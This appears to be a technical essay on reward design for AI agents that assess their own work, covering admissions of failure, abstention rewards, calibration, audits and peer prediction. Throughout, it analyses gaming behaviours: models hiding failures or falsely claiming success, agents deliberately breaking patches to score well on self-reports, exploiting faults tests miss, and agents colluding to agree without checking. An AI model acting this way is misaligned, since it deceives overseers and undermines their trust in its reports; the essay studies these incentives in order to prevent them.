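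The assumption seems unsafe for trained models. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. They started from a model that had learned from examples to report its failures, and then rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 training runs, the share of puzzles solved ended between 34 and 49 per cent, but the share of failures admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. The starting model admitted 68 per cent. Half of the runs ended above that figure and half below, so the reward did not consistently teach models to hide their failures, and the outcome depended mostly on chance. In the most extreme of eight further tests, the researchers continued training ten times from one half-trained model, changing only the later random sampling, and the resulting models admitted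 between 11 and 88 per cent of their failures.

The same thing happened with a phrase unrelated to failure, "Thanks for the question". When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should open with it, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

An outcome reward isn't completely neutral towards admissions of failure. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, so an admission is penalized along with the rest of a failed attempt. Feng and colleagues found that this counted against admitting in all 517 groups where it mattered. Exempting the admission from the penalty raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points in a pilot with three pairs of runs, but larger experiments did not show that it made runs more alike. The models were small and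 the tasks artificial, and smaller tests on two other model families did not show the same large spread between runs.

A penalty for drifting away from the starting model on failed attempts did make the runs more alike. The standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 0.19 to 0.09 on the number puzzle, though the model solved fewer puzzles. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 0.28 to 0.09, and false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 per cent of failures. The penalty preserves the model's existing tendency to admit failure, so it doesn't help if the model never had one.

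### Rewarding confessions

An alternative is to reward the admission itself. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models with an explicit reward for confessions in a reporting channel. Feng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such rewards can be effective, and in their own experiments with code, a direct reward increased admissions as long as the model still made some. Once admissions had disappeared from the model's attempts, the reward had nothing to reinforce. Designers should therefore start rewarding admissions before training has eliminated them, or first train the model on examples of them.

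Whether a reward for confessions also encourages the model to check its work depends on what the grader compares the confession with. If the grader rewards the model for disclosing all the information it has, "I did not check" earns as much as "I checked, and it fails", so a model that loses anything by checking is better off not checking. If the grader compares the confession with the results of hidden tests, and the model can still run a check before it confesses, the reward is a scoring rule and can make the check worthwhile. Suppose the model gets 1 for a working patch and h for correctly reporting success or failure. If the prior probability that the patch works is 0.7, checking raises the chance of a correct report from 0.7 to 1, so h must be at least 1/6 to make up for the 0.05 the model loses by checking. The incentive to work carefully is unchanged, because an honestly reported success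 still earns 1 more than an honestly reported failure.

Feng and colleagues also found that telling a model it has failed may not make it admit the failure. In one experiment on the number puzzle, they inserted a message saying that a verifier had found the attempt incorrect. This made the models' admissions no more consistent than inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report. On a separate grid puzzle, models hardly checked their answers until the researchers added examples of checking to the training data. A reward that makes a model check its answers may therefore need another reward, or examples, to make it report the result.

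### Credit for "I don't know"

A model that answers "I don't know" admits, in effect, that it expects to fail. Most tests of language models give no credit for this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives partial credit at most. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which grades software patches by whether they pass unit tests. Under such grading, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

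The paper proposes stating a confidence target t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), so the model should answer only if it is more than t confident. The penalty is 1 when t is 0.5 and 9 when t is 0.9. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) presents the same idea in another form, where a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t. This second form is the patch agent's reward with t in place of b.

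They want the rule to appear in the question because the right threshold depends on the stakes. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people an elevator can hold. If the question states the threshold, a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't, so one model can be best at every threshold. A designer could likewise tell a coding agent the value of b for each task instead of training it on a single value.

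Kalai and colleagues call the two forms strategically equivalent because a penalty of L for errors leads to the same choices as a reward of L / (1 + L) for abstaining. That is true once a model's belief is fixed, but it need not be true while the model can still look something up. Suppose a search raises the model's chance of answering correctly from 0.3 to 0.8, and the model searches only if this raises its expected score by more than 0.1. If only correct answers count, searching raises the expected score by 0.5, so the model will search. If abstaining earns 0.75, searching raises the expected score only from 0.75 to 0.8, so the model will abstain without searching. With the matching penalty of 3 for errors, abstaining earns 0 and answering after a search earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model will search again.

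Credit for abstaining thus rewards the model for being honest about what it knows, but it can reduce the incentive to find out more. The penalty avoids this here because a correct answer still earns 1 more than abstaining. The same scheme works for the patch agent. If the agent gets 1 for a working patch, 0 for an admission and −L for a broken patch, it works carefully and checks whenever L is at least 1/6.

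Credit for abstaining makes a check more valuable when the check can only reveal that an answer is doubtful. Kalai and colleagues tested such a check on GPT-5 and three other leading models with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The check reduced wrong answers for all four models, but it also discarded some right ones. This reduced accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has no reason to adopt the check.

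### Training models to abstain

Several groups have used rewards like these in training, often giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at one half. *TruthRL* (2025) found that rewarding only correct answers quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward kept it at a meaningful level. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values could substantially reduce wrong answers with little loss of performance, particularly for larger models. *TIAR* (2026) lets the user set a risk level t and gives 2t − 1 for abstaining, which again makes t the threshold if wrong answers earn −1.

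*KARL* (2026) reports that the three-level reward can also push a model into an "abstention trap" early in training, from which the model does not recover. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, answering wrongly seven times and abstaining once. GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of about 2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38, so the update strongly favours abstaining. *KARL* found that groups like this, containing only wrong answers and abstentions, dominated what the model learned about abstaining. If the model later abstains in all eight attempts, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and nothing pushes it to try answering again.

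*TruthRL* used the same three rewards and did not report such a collapse, which may be because its models succeeded more often. *TruthRL* found that abstention became less common over training in groups with at least one correct answer. A model that answers correctly one time in four will produce at least one correct answer in 90 per cent of groups of eight, but a model that succeeds one time in twenty will do so in only 34 per cent. A model that is still bad at a task is therefore at greater risk of learning to give up on it. This suggests introducing the admission reward once the model is reasonably competent.

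*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents its results as a caveat to the case for penalizing errors. A reward can make the right behaviour optimal and still fail to teach it during training. The paper's fix is close to a method in which the model always answers and states its confidence, and the reward adds a quadratic score for that confidence to the mark for correctness. Since the model never abstains, it keeps producing attempts it can learn from. The paper adds that correctness must have the larger weight. If correctness had a weight of 1 and the quadratic score a weight of 2, for example, the expected reward for a model that stated its confidence honestly would be 2 for an answer it knew to be wrong and only 1.92 for one with a 10 per cent chance of being right.

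*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and sets the reward for abstaining separately for each question. The reward is one minus the agent's estimated chance of answering correctly, minus a penalty that adjusts during training to correct for abstaining too often or too rarely. The agent therefore gets a larger reward for abstaining on questions it usually gets wrong. This seems sensible if the agent's ability is fixed, but its ability may depend on how thoroughly it searches.

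In the patch example, the rule without its adjusting penalty could leave a careless agent with no reason to improve. If the agent works carefully and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, the reward for admitting failure is 0.3, which is low enough for careful work to remain its best choice. If it works carelessly and succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the reward is 0.6. At that reward, if it checks its work afterwards, it expects 0.71 from working carelessly and only 0.63 from working carefully. The adjusting penalty might break this pattern by lowering the reward when the agent abstains too often. A designer could also avoid it by basing the reward on how often a careful agent would succeed, instead of on the agent's own record.

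## When the agent produces the work it reports on

If an agent's reward depends only on how accurately it assesses its own work, it can do very well by failing on purpose and saying so. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't control the weather, an agent that writes a patch can predict that the patch will fail and then make that prediction true by breaking it.

### Failing on purpose

If an agent cannot influence the state, the V-shaped rule gives it the strongest incentive to check. In the patch example, the reward is 3/7 for a correct "works", 1 for a correct "fails" and 0 for a wrong verdict. An agent that does honest work and runs the perfect check earns 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.6 on average, or 0.55 after the cost of the check. But an agent that writes the patch itself can earn 1 by handing in an empty file and reporting that it fails.

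The high reward for "fails" gives the agent a strong incentive to fail deliberately, but less lopsided rules also create this incentive. Under the quadratic rule, a deliberate failure earns 1, while honest, checked work earns 0.95. It is easiest for the agent to report accurately when it is certain of the outcome, and it can always be certain of a failure it caused.

The problem is older than language models. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) points out that a company's internal betting market on a product release may reward employees for sabotaging the release. The paper characterises the proper scoring rules that avoid this, and finds that with n forecasters such rules can cost the principal roughly n times as much in the worst case. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper rules can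 also encourage manipulation when the forecast influences the outcome.

### A bonus for patches that work

The designer can add a bonus λ whenever the patch works, whatever the agent reports. Sabotage still earns 1. An agent with belief q that leaves its patch alone and says "fails" now expects

λq + (1 − q) = 1 + (λ − 1)q

If λ is greater than 1, the agent expects more than 1 from an honest "fails" at every belief above zero, so it never gains from sabotage. A smaller bonus can make sabotage the better choice. For example, if λ = 0.8 and a noisy test has just lowered the agent's belief to 0.55, it expects 0.89 from an honest "fails" but would get 1 by breaking the patch.

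The bonus adds a straight line to V, the agent's best expected reward at each belief, so it changes the slope of V but leaves the gain from a perfect check at 0.3. By the tangent formulas, the slope at an honest report is the reward if the patch works minus the reward if it fails. Better work moves the agent's belief to the right, and sabotage moves it to the far left. V has to bend upwards to reward checking, and it must never slope downwards, or the agent could gain from sabotage.

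A convex curve has its lowest slope at its left end, so the designer only needs to check that end. There, the agent reports that its patch will certainly fail, and a patch that works anyway must earn at least as much as one that fails. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that, for smooth rules, this condition and properness are together necessary and sufficient.

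If rewards must fit into a range of 1, the bonus also weakens the agent's incentive to check. With λ = 1, saying "fails" earns 1 whatever the tests show, and saying "works" earns 10/7 or nothing. Dividing these rewards by 10/7 to fit the range gives the admission reward of the previous section with b = 0.7, and the gain from a perfect check falls to 0.21.

A bonus just large enough to prevent sabotage may still leave the agent careless. Suppose again that careful work costs 0.2 and raises the chance of a working patch from 0.4 to 0.7. With λ = 1.1, the agent earns about 0.53 more for honestly reporting a success than for honestly reporting a failure, so careful work raises its expected reward by only 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.16, which is less than the 0.2 it costs. The bonus must be at least 1.24 for an agent that checks to also work carefully.

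### Correctness minus squared error

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained language models with a reward of this kind. The model answers a question and states its confidence q as a number between 0 and 1. Its reward is

x − (q − x)²

where x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with success probability p that states its confidence honestly expects

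p × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p) × p² = p − p(1 − p) = p²

Without a check, the expected reward is p², which rises from 0 when failure is certain to 1 when success is certain. A perfect check raises it to p, so the gain from checking is p − p² = p(1 − p). In the patch example that is 0.21, the same as under the quadratic rule 1 − (q − x)². The quadratic rule differs only in adding 1 to the reward for every failure. This addition doesn't change a forecaster's incentives, but it rewards an agent that writes the patch for failing.

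Damani and colleagues prove a general theorem for rewards of the form λx − S(q, x), where S is a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Stating true confidence is best for every answer exactly when S is proper. Among answers with honest confidence, one that is more likely to be right never earns less, exactly when

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

The left-hand side is how much larger the confidence penalty is when the work turns out right than when it turns out wrong. For squared error, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never above 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough.

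A logarithmic penalty fails the condition however large the bonus is. If the agent reports a chance of success q, the penalty is −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, and the difference grows without limit as q approaches 0. With a bonus of 1, certain failure reported as q = 0 scores 0, while a coin flip reported as q = 0.5 scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An honestly reported attempt scores better than certain failure only when its chance of success is above about 0.65.

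This table compares the rewards in the patch example, after subtracting 0.05 for a perfect check and 0.2 for careful work.

| Plan | V-shaped alone | V-shaped, bonus 1.1 | V-shaped, bonus 1.5 | Correctness − squared error | Correctness − log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, then check | 0.35 | 1.12 | **1.40** | **0.45** | **0.45** |
| Careful, unchecked | 0.10 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 0.29 | −0.11 |
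| Careless, then check | 0.72 | **1.16** | 1.32 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Careless, unchecked | 0.60 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.16 | −0.27 |
| Break the patch and say so | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The logarithmic penalty does no harm here because the perfect check removes all doubt about whether the patch works. An agent can escape the penalty either by finding out whether its patch works or by making sure that it doesn't, and in this example finding out earns a higher reward. Sabotage becomes attractive when no good check is available or when checking takes too much effort.

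The squared-error reward has a weakness on hard tasks, where it rewards improvement less than plain pass/fail does. An unchecked improvement in the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the expected reward by 0.03, compared with 0.1 under pass/fail. Above a success rate of one half, the squared-error reward increases more with improvement than the pass/fail reward does.

The reward is also closely related to the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed, under which a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) and an abstention earns 0. Tan and colleagues show that averaging these scores over many values of t always produces a reward that is safe from sabotage. If the targets have density 2(1 − t), so that low targets are more common than high ones, the average is exactly x − (q − x)². Stating a confidence of 0.7 is then like answering whenever the target is below 0.7 and abstaining otherwise.

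### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from two different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for some questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They trained another copy of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, a change they thought might help when confidence was badly wrong.

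Their main comparison was with the same model trained on correctness alone and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also trained separate classifiers to predict whether that model's answers were right. To calculate the calibration error in the table below, they sorted answers into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers in each group.

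| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only, best classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: correctness − squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
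| Mathematics: correctness only, best classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| Mathematics: correctness − squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, as one would expect from the theorem. The improvement was similar on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model but smaller on Qwen3-8B, where calibration error on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

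A model can have a low calibration error even if its stated confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and always stated 62.1 per cent confidence would have no calibration error, and its average squared error would be about 0.235. The trained model's average squared error was 0.21, only slightly better. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

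Damani and colleagues also confirmed in training that rewarding self-assessment alone is dangerous. They took the model that had reached 63 per cent accuracy and continued training it with only the squared-error term. Accuracy fell to zero as the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

Applying the confidence reward only to the text after the answer prevented the collapse without any bonus for correctness. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 per cent, with a calibration error of 0.08. This puts the model back in the weather forecaster's position, because the confidence reward no longer directly reinforces the text that produces the answer. But checks made before the answer also go unrewarded, so a designer who wants the confidence reward to encourage checks would have to place them after the answer.

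### When the bonus is too small

The evidence on the logarithmic penalty was mixed at first. Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and predicted the next one. It could also give an invalid answer with confidence 0. The model did this nearly every time under the logarithmic penalty, while under the squared error it kept guessing and was right 34.4 per cent of the time. But on HotpotQA the logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy only to 59.5 per cent, and they concluded that many real datasets might not cause the problem.

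Tan and colleagues found this effect on real datasets a year later, mainly with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, the logarithmic penalty cut accuracy from 63 to 20 per cent on the easiest questions and from 21 to 2 per cent on the hardest. They also doubled the squared-error term, which makes the expected reward p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of success. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model should do better by giving up on harder questions. Accuracy fell from 63 to 53 per cent on the easiest questions and from 21 to 10 per cent on the hardest. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

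The failures did not follow the thresholds exactly. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to zero, although a model trained on correctness alone solved 53 per cent of the easiest ones. An agent maximizing its expected reward would have kept trying the problems it usually solved. Perhaps the model could not tell these problems from the rest, in which case giving up on every problem would have been close to its best option. On an easier mathematics set and on unmodified HotpotQA, accuracy fell only slightly.

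Most rewards that met the condition kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. But one hybrid of the squared and logarithmic penalties also met the condition and reached only 33 per cent accuracy on the easiest DeepMath problems, so removing the incentive to fail doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

A designer can still use a logarithmic penalty if she gives it a small weight and limits the confidence the model can state. With a weight of about 0.19, the expected reward rises with the chance of success as long as that chance is above 1 in 203. Tan and colleagues saw no deliberate failure under this version.

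### Several answers at once

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to questions on which a model should offer several possibilities, such as which illness a patient has. The model lists K different answers and gives a confidence for each. Its reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared error of its K confidences.

The averaging makes deliberate failure even less attractive, because a right answer still earns a full point while the penalty for a confidence error is divided by K. It also reduces the gain from checking. If a check only settles whether one listed answer is right, the gain is p(1 − p)/K. At a prior of 0.7 this is 0.07 with three answers and 0.042 with five, so a model that needs a gain of 0.05 to justify a check would run it in the first case but not in the second. The gain would be larger if the model could replace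 an answer it found to be wrong.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers in one response and compared it with a model trained on single answers and sampled three times.

| Task | Right answers per three: sampled separately / as a set | Accuracy of one answer: single / first in set | Calibration error of that answer: single / first in set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | 0.65 / 0.77 | 55% / 43% | 0.02 / 0.01 |
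| HotpotQA with paragraphs missing | 0.22 / 0.27 | 17% / 19% | 0.13 / 0.31 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.89 / 1.38 | 27% / 48% | 0.53 / 0.37 |

The sets contained more right answers on all three tasks, but the model's first diagnosis was less accurate. On HotpotQA, the confidences for its three answers tended to add up to 1, even though the right answer was usually not among the three. The reward penalized this, but training didn't remove it.

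### Calibration without a check to buy

All of these experiments test whether a model reports its beliefs well, not whether a reward makes it put effort into gathering information. The models had no tools, could not ask for the missing paragraphs, and faced no penalty for the tokens they used.

The closest Damani and colleagues' model came to checking its answer was to discuss possible errors after giving it. When they told the trained model to leave this discussion out, its average response on HotpotQA shrank from 249 to 113 tokens and its squared error rose from 0.21 to 0.23, so the discussion added about 0.02 to the reward. Tokens were not penalized, so the model gained by including the discussion, and its responses did grow longer during training. If the discussion had carried a penalty of 0.05, the model would have earned more reward by leaving it out.

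The combined reward also won't necessarily make a model search more than a reward for correctness alone would. Suppose a search raises the chance of a right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, whatever it finds. Searching then raises the expected reward by 0.4 under correctness alone, and by 0.6² − 0.2² = 0.32 under the combined reward. If the search raises the chance from 0.6 to 0.9, the increases are 0.3 and 0.45. The combined reward gives the stronger incentive only when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, unless the model also learns from the search which answers to doubt.

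### One reward for investigating and for working

Papireddygari and Waggoner give the general theory of paying an agent for both information and work. In their model, the principal first offers a menu of bets on the outcome. The agent privately decides whether to pay for information, then picks a bet, which the principal sees. He then privately chooses how to do the work. Finally, both see the outcome and the principal pays him. A coding agent fits this timing if it can investigate a fault, then says how confident it is that its repair will work, and then makes the repair.

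For the work alone, a graph shows which ways of working the principal can induce. Each way of working is a point, with its chance of success on the horizontal axis and its cost on the vertical axis. The principal can induce only those that touch a string stretched underneath the points. Careless work is at (0.4, 0) and careful work is at (0.7, 0.2). Middling work, with a 0.5 chance of success and a cost of 0.1, lies above the string because an agent that works carefully one time in three and carelessly otherwise succeeds just as often at a cost of 0.067.

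To induce careful work, the principal draws a line that touches the string at that point without rising above it. If any payment would be negative, she shifts the line up until none is. The line's slope is the extra reward for success, which must be at least 2/3 here. When the principal wants only information, the solution is the V with its tip at the prior, or its equivalent for more than two outcomes.

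When the agent does both, each possible finding has its own string, and the bet for that finding must touch it at the work that the principal wants. The whole plan also has to beat every way of working without information. If the information costs κ, this requires

average over findings of (V − cost of the planned work) − κ ≥ V without information − cost of the work

for every kind of work the agent could do uninformed. Papireddygari and Waggoner found no simple formula for the cheapest menu, but a computer can find it by linear programming, and it never needs more bets than there are possible findings.

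The principal has to use the slope of a single curve to make the work worthwhile, and can use the bend of the same curve to make the investigation worthwhile. Suppose a fault is equally likely to be simple or deep. A quick repair takes no effort and works on 90 per cent of simple faults and 10 per cent of deep ones. A thorough repair takes 0.2 units of effort and works on 90 per cent of simple faults and 60 per cent of deep ones. Investigating first takes 0.11 units. The principal wants the agent to investigate first and save thorough repairs for deep faults.

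| Plan | Pass/fail | Correctness − squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate, then choose the repair | 0.54 | **0.375** |
| Always repair thoroughly | **0.55** | 0.363 |
| Always repair quickly | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Under pass/fail grading, the agent skips the investigation and repairs everything thoroughly. A much larger reward for success would not change this, because the first two plans produce working patches equally often. Adding the squared-error term leads the agent to investigate, because it rewards the agent for knowing which repairs are doubtful.

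If thorough repairs worked on 90 per cent of deep faults too, the agent would be 90 per cent confident under either plan. No reward based on its report and the outcome could then make it investigate, because they would not show whether it had.

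## Grading when the right answer is not known

Every rule so far compares the agent's report with the state, but a grader often cannot find out what the state is. Tests miss some faults, and nobody may ever find out whether a research report reached the right conclusion. The principal then has to base the reward on something else, such as an imperfect test, an occasional audit or a second agent's report.

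### Tests that miss faults

In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Xia (2025) studies a firm that hires a consultant to predict whether a new product will be profitable in the long run. The firm has to pay him years before it finds out, so it bases his pay on his report and a noisy signal such as early sales.

Xia proves that if the state has only two values, any informative indication of it, however noisy, lets the firm get the consultant to do any research he is capable of and report it honestly. His incentives depend only on his expected pay in each state, and the firm can produce any pattern of expected pay by making the payments differ more. But if payments cannot be negative, the cost can grow without limit as the noise increases.

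A reward designer runs into a similar limit if her rewards have to fit a fixed range. Suppose the agent reports on a patch that somebody else wrote (so it cannot profit by breaking the patch), and the hidden tests pass every working patch but catch only a share d of the broken ones. The agent's own check is still perfect. It can learn whether the patch works, but not what the tests will show. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best rule is the V-shaped one, applied to the test result instead of the state, and its gain is

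0.21 × d / (1 − 0.3d)

The denominator is the chance that a patch passes the tests. The numerator is 0.7 × 0.3d, because the patch is found to work seven times in ten, and that finding raises the chance of passing by 0.3d.

| Share of broken patches that the tests catch | Gain if the reward is 1 for matching the tests | Gain under the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Three quarters | 0.15 | 0.20 |
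| Half | 0 | 0.12 |
| A quarter | 0 | 0.057 |
| A fifth | 0 | 0.045 |

Suppose the tests catch only a quarter of broken patches and the agent earns 1 for matching their result. It will then say "works" even about a patch it knows is broken, because the patch will probably pass. The best rule instead gives 1 for saying "fails" when the tests fail and only 0.08 for saying "works" when they pass. An agent that has found a fault then expects 0.25 from reporting it and 0.06 from hiding it. If checking a patch takes effort worth 0.05 to the agent, the tests must catch at least two in nine broken patches for any rule of this kind to make checking worthwhile.

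Xia assumes that the consultant can learn about the indication only by learning about the state. This looks doubtful for a coding agent, which may know what kinds of fault tests usually miss. If it finds such a fault, it expects the patch to pass the tests, so it does best by saying "works". The rule above corrects for faults that the tests miss at random, but not for misses that the agent can foresee.

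Noise also does more damage when the state has more than two values. Suppose a correct patch always passes the tests, one that crashes never does, and one that runs but gives subtly wrong results passes half the time. An agent that is sure the patch is subtly wrong expects the same test results as one that thinks it equally likely to be correct or to crash. No reward based only on whether the patch passes can give the agent a reason to find out which of these two situations it is in. Xia's general condition for getting any feasible research is that no state's distribution of test results can be a weighted combination of the others'. This requires at least as many possible results as states, so a designer could help by recording how a patch failed as well as whether it did.

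Xia also finds that the best indications for setting pay differ from the best ones for making decisions. To put labels on one of his examples, suppose half of all products are profitable. Early sales correctly indicate whether a product is profitable 70 per cent of the time. A customer survey is good for half of the profitable products and a fifth of the unprofitable ones. A good survey makes the firm 71 per cent sure of a profit, while good sales make it 70 per cent sure, so the survey is more useful to a firm that needs slightly more than 70 per cent confidence before it expands. But sales are always the cheaper basis for the consultant's pay. To make a correct report worth 1 more than a wrong one in either state, the firm has to pay an average of about 0.75 even for wrong reports if it uses sales, and about 1.02 if it uses the survey. If rewards are limited to a range of 1, the gain from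 a perfect check is 0.2 under sales and 0.115 under the survey.

### Random audits

Instead of testing every patch badly, the grader could test a few of them thoroughly. Suppose it establishes the true state with probability a, whatever the agent reports, and otherwise gives a flat reward k. An agent with belief q then expects

a × V(q) + (1 − a) × k

The flat part is the same at every belief, so it cancels when the agent compares checking with not checking. The gain from checking is therefore *a*, the share of reports audited, times the gain if the grader always knew the state. In the patch example, the largest gain with a fully informed grader is 0.3 and the agent gives up 0.05 to check, so *a* must be at least 1/6. For the noisy check described earlier, the largest such gain is 0.086, so the grader would have to audit 58 per cent of reports.

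This condition restricts an employer more than a reward designer. A human tester puts in the effort whether or not an audit follows, but a designer who subtracts a penalty for checking from the reward can leave unaudited attempts out of training. The gain and the penalty then both apply only to audited attempts, so checking is worthwhile at any audit rate. Keeping the unaudited attempts in training with a flat reward could do harm, because the penalty for checking would be the only difference between them. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would scale up even a small penalty, and every unaudited group that mixed attempts with and without checks would train the model to check less.

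The designer still has to choose the audited tasks at random. If she audits only tasks that are easy to verify, and those look different from the rest, the model may learn to check its work only on that kind of task.

The designer can audit admitted failures less often. In the earlier example, she discarded patches untested when the agent admitted failure, so she could offer a reward of at most about 0.93 for an admission. With a higher reward, the agent would have admitted failure on every patch without checking. If she instead tests one in fourteen of the discarded patches and withholds the reward when a patch works, the agent has no reason to admit failure without checking at any admission reward up to 1.

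### Paying for a second opinion

*Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies a principal who can pay to inspect an agent's work more closely. In the paper's example, a customer buys code from an AI service and cannot see which model the service used. She can find out for almost nothing whether the code compiles, or pay a skilled programmer to review it. The service's effort changes the code's quality, so the service is a worker and not an expert in the earlier sense, but the economics of inspection are similar.

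In one example from Garbuz and colleagues, a customer (the principal) hires a service whose good work is worth 2 to her and costs the service 1. Bad work is worth nothing, and she cannot tell the two apart without a review that costs 1. If she reviews every job, she spends 1 on the review and 1 on the service, and is left with nothing. Suppose she instead commits to reviewing one job in ten and pays 10 when a review finds good work, and nothing otherwise. The service still earns 1 on average for good work, but she spends an average of only 0.1 on reviews and keeps 0.9. If she reviews one job in a hundred and pays 100, she keeps 0.99. Garbuz and colleagues prove that, in general, there is no best contract of this kind if the principal wants to review at all and reviews cost anything, because rarer reviews with larger payments are always cheaper.

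Either of two restrictions restores a best contract. The first is that inspection can never increase the agent's payment. The second is that the principal cannot commit to an inspection rate, so she must be willing to carry out any random inspection when the time comes. In a numerical example, always inspecting after a good first signal costs the principal 6.6 in total. Random inspection costs 6.375 if it can only reduce pay, and 6.315 if she cannot commit. Without either restriction, she could get as close to 6 as she liked.

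A designer can commit to an audit rate and offer large rewards without spending money, but large rewards slow learning. Suppose she audits one report in a hundred, multiplies the V-shaped reward by 100, and deducts 0.05 for every check. The average advantage of checking is still 0.25, but the rewards vary so much that she would need about 900 attempts with the check and 900 without before the difference between their averages exceeded its standard error. If she audited every report, two of each would be enough. A cap on the size of rewards therefore makes sense in training too, and it brings back a minimum audit rate if the 0.05 is deducted for checks on unaudited reports as well.

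### Comparing one agent's report with another's

A principal who can't audit at all can hire several experts and compare what they say. Platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk let a customer give the same task to several workers and pay only those whose answers match. In 2013 a programme at the US National Science Foundation had applicants review each other's proposals, and adjusted each applicant's ranking based on how closely their reviews matched the group's.

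In *Monitoring experts*, Azrieli (2021) credits Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) with the first explicit proposal to induce effort and honesty by comparing raters' reports. Their method, now called peer prediction, pairs each rater with another. The grader converts the first rater's report into a prediction of the second's and scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule.

In the patch example, suppose a second agent examines the same patch and is right nine times in ten. If the first agent is certain that the patch works, the grader predicts a 0.9 chance that the second will say "works", and the expected quadratic score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91. If the first agent reports only the prior of 0.7, the prediction is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and the expected score is 0.776. The gain from a perfect check is therefore 0.134, compared with 0.21 if the grader knew whether the patch works.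 The grader needs to know the second agent's error rate to make these predictions.

This works only if the second agent looks at the patch. Suppose two agents can each run the perfect check for 0.05, and each earns a bonus of 1 whenever they agree. Each nets 0.95 if both check and report honestly, but 1 if both say "works" without looking.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a correction for agents that work on many tasks. The grader takes the rate at which two agents agree about the same task and subtracts the rate at which they agree across unrelated tasks. Two honest checkers always agree about the same patch. Their reports on two different patches match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so each scores 1 − 0.58 = 0.42 before the cost of the check. Two agents that always say "works" agree as often across patches as on the same one, so they score zero.

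| What the two agents do | Plain bonus, after costs | Corrected score, after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Both check and report honestly | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| One checks, the other always says "works": the checker gets | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| One checks, the other always says "works": the other gets | 0.70 | 0 |
| Both always say "works" | 1 | 0 |
| Both say "works" only if the patch is short | 1 | 0.50 |

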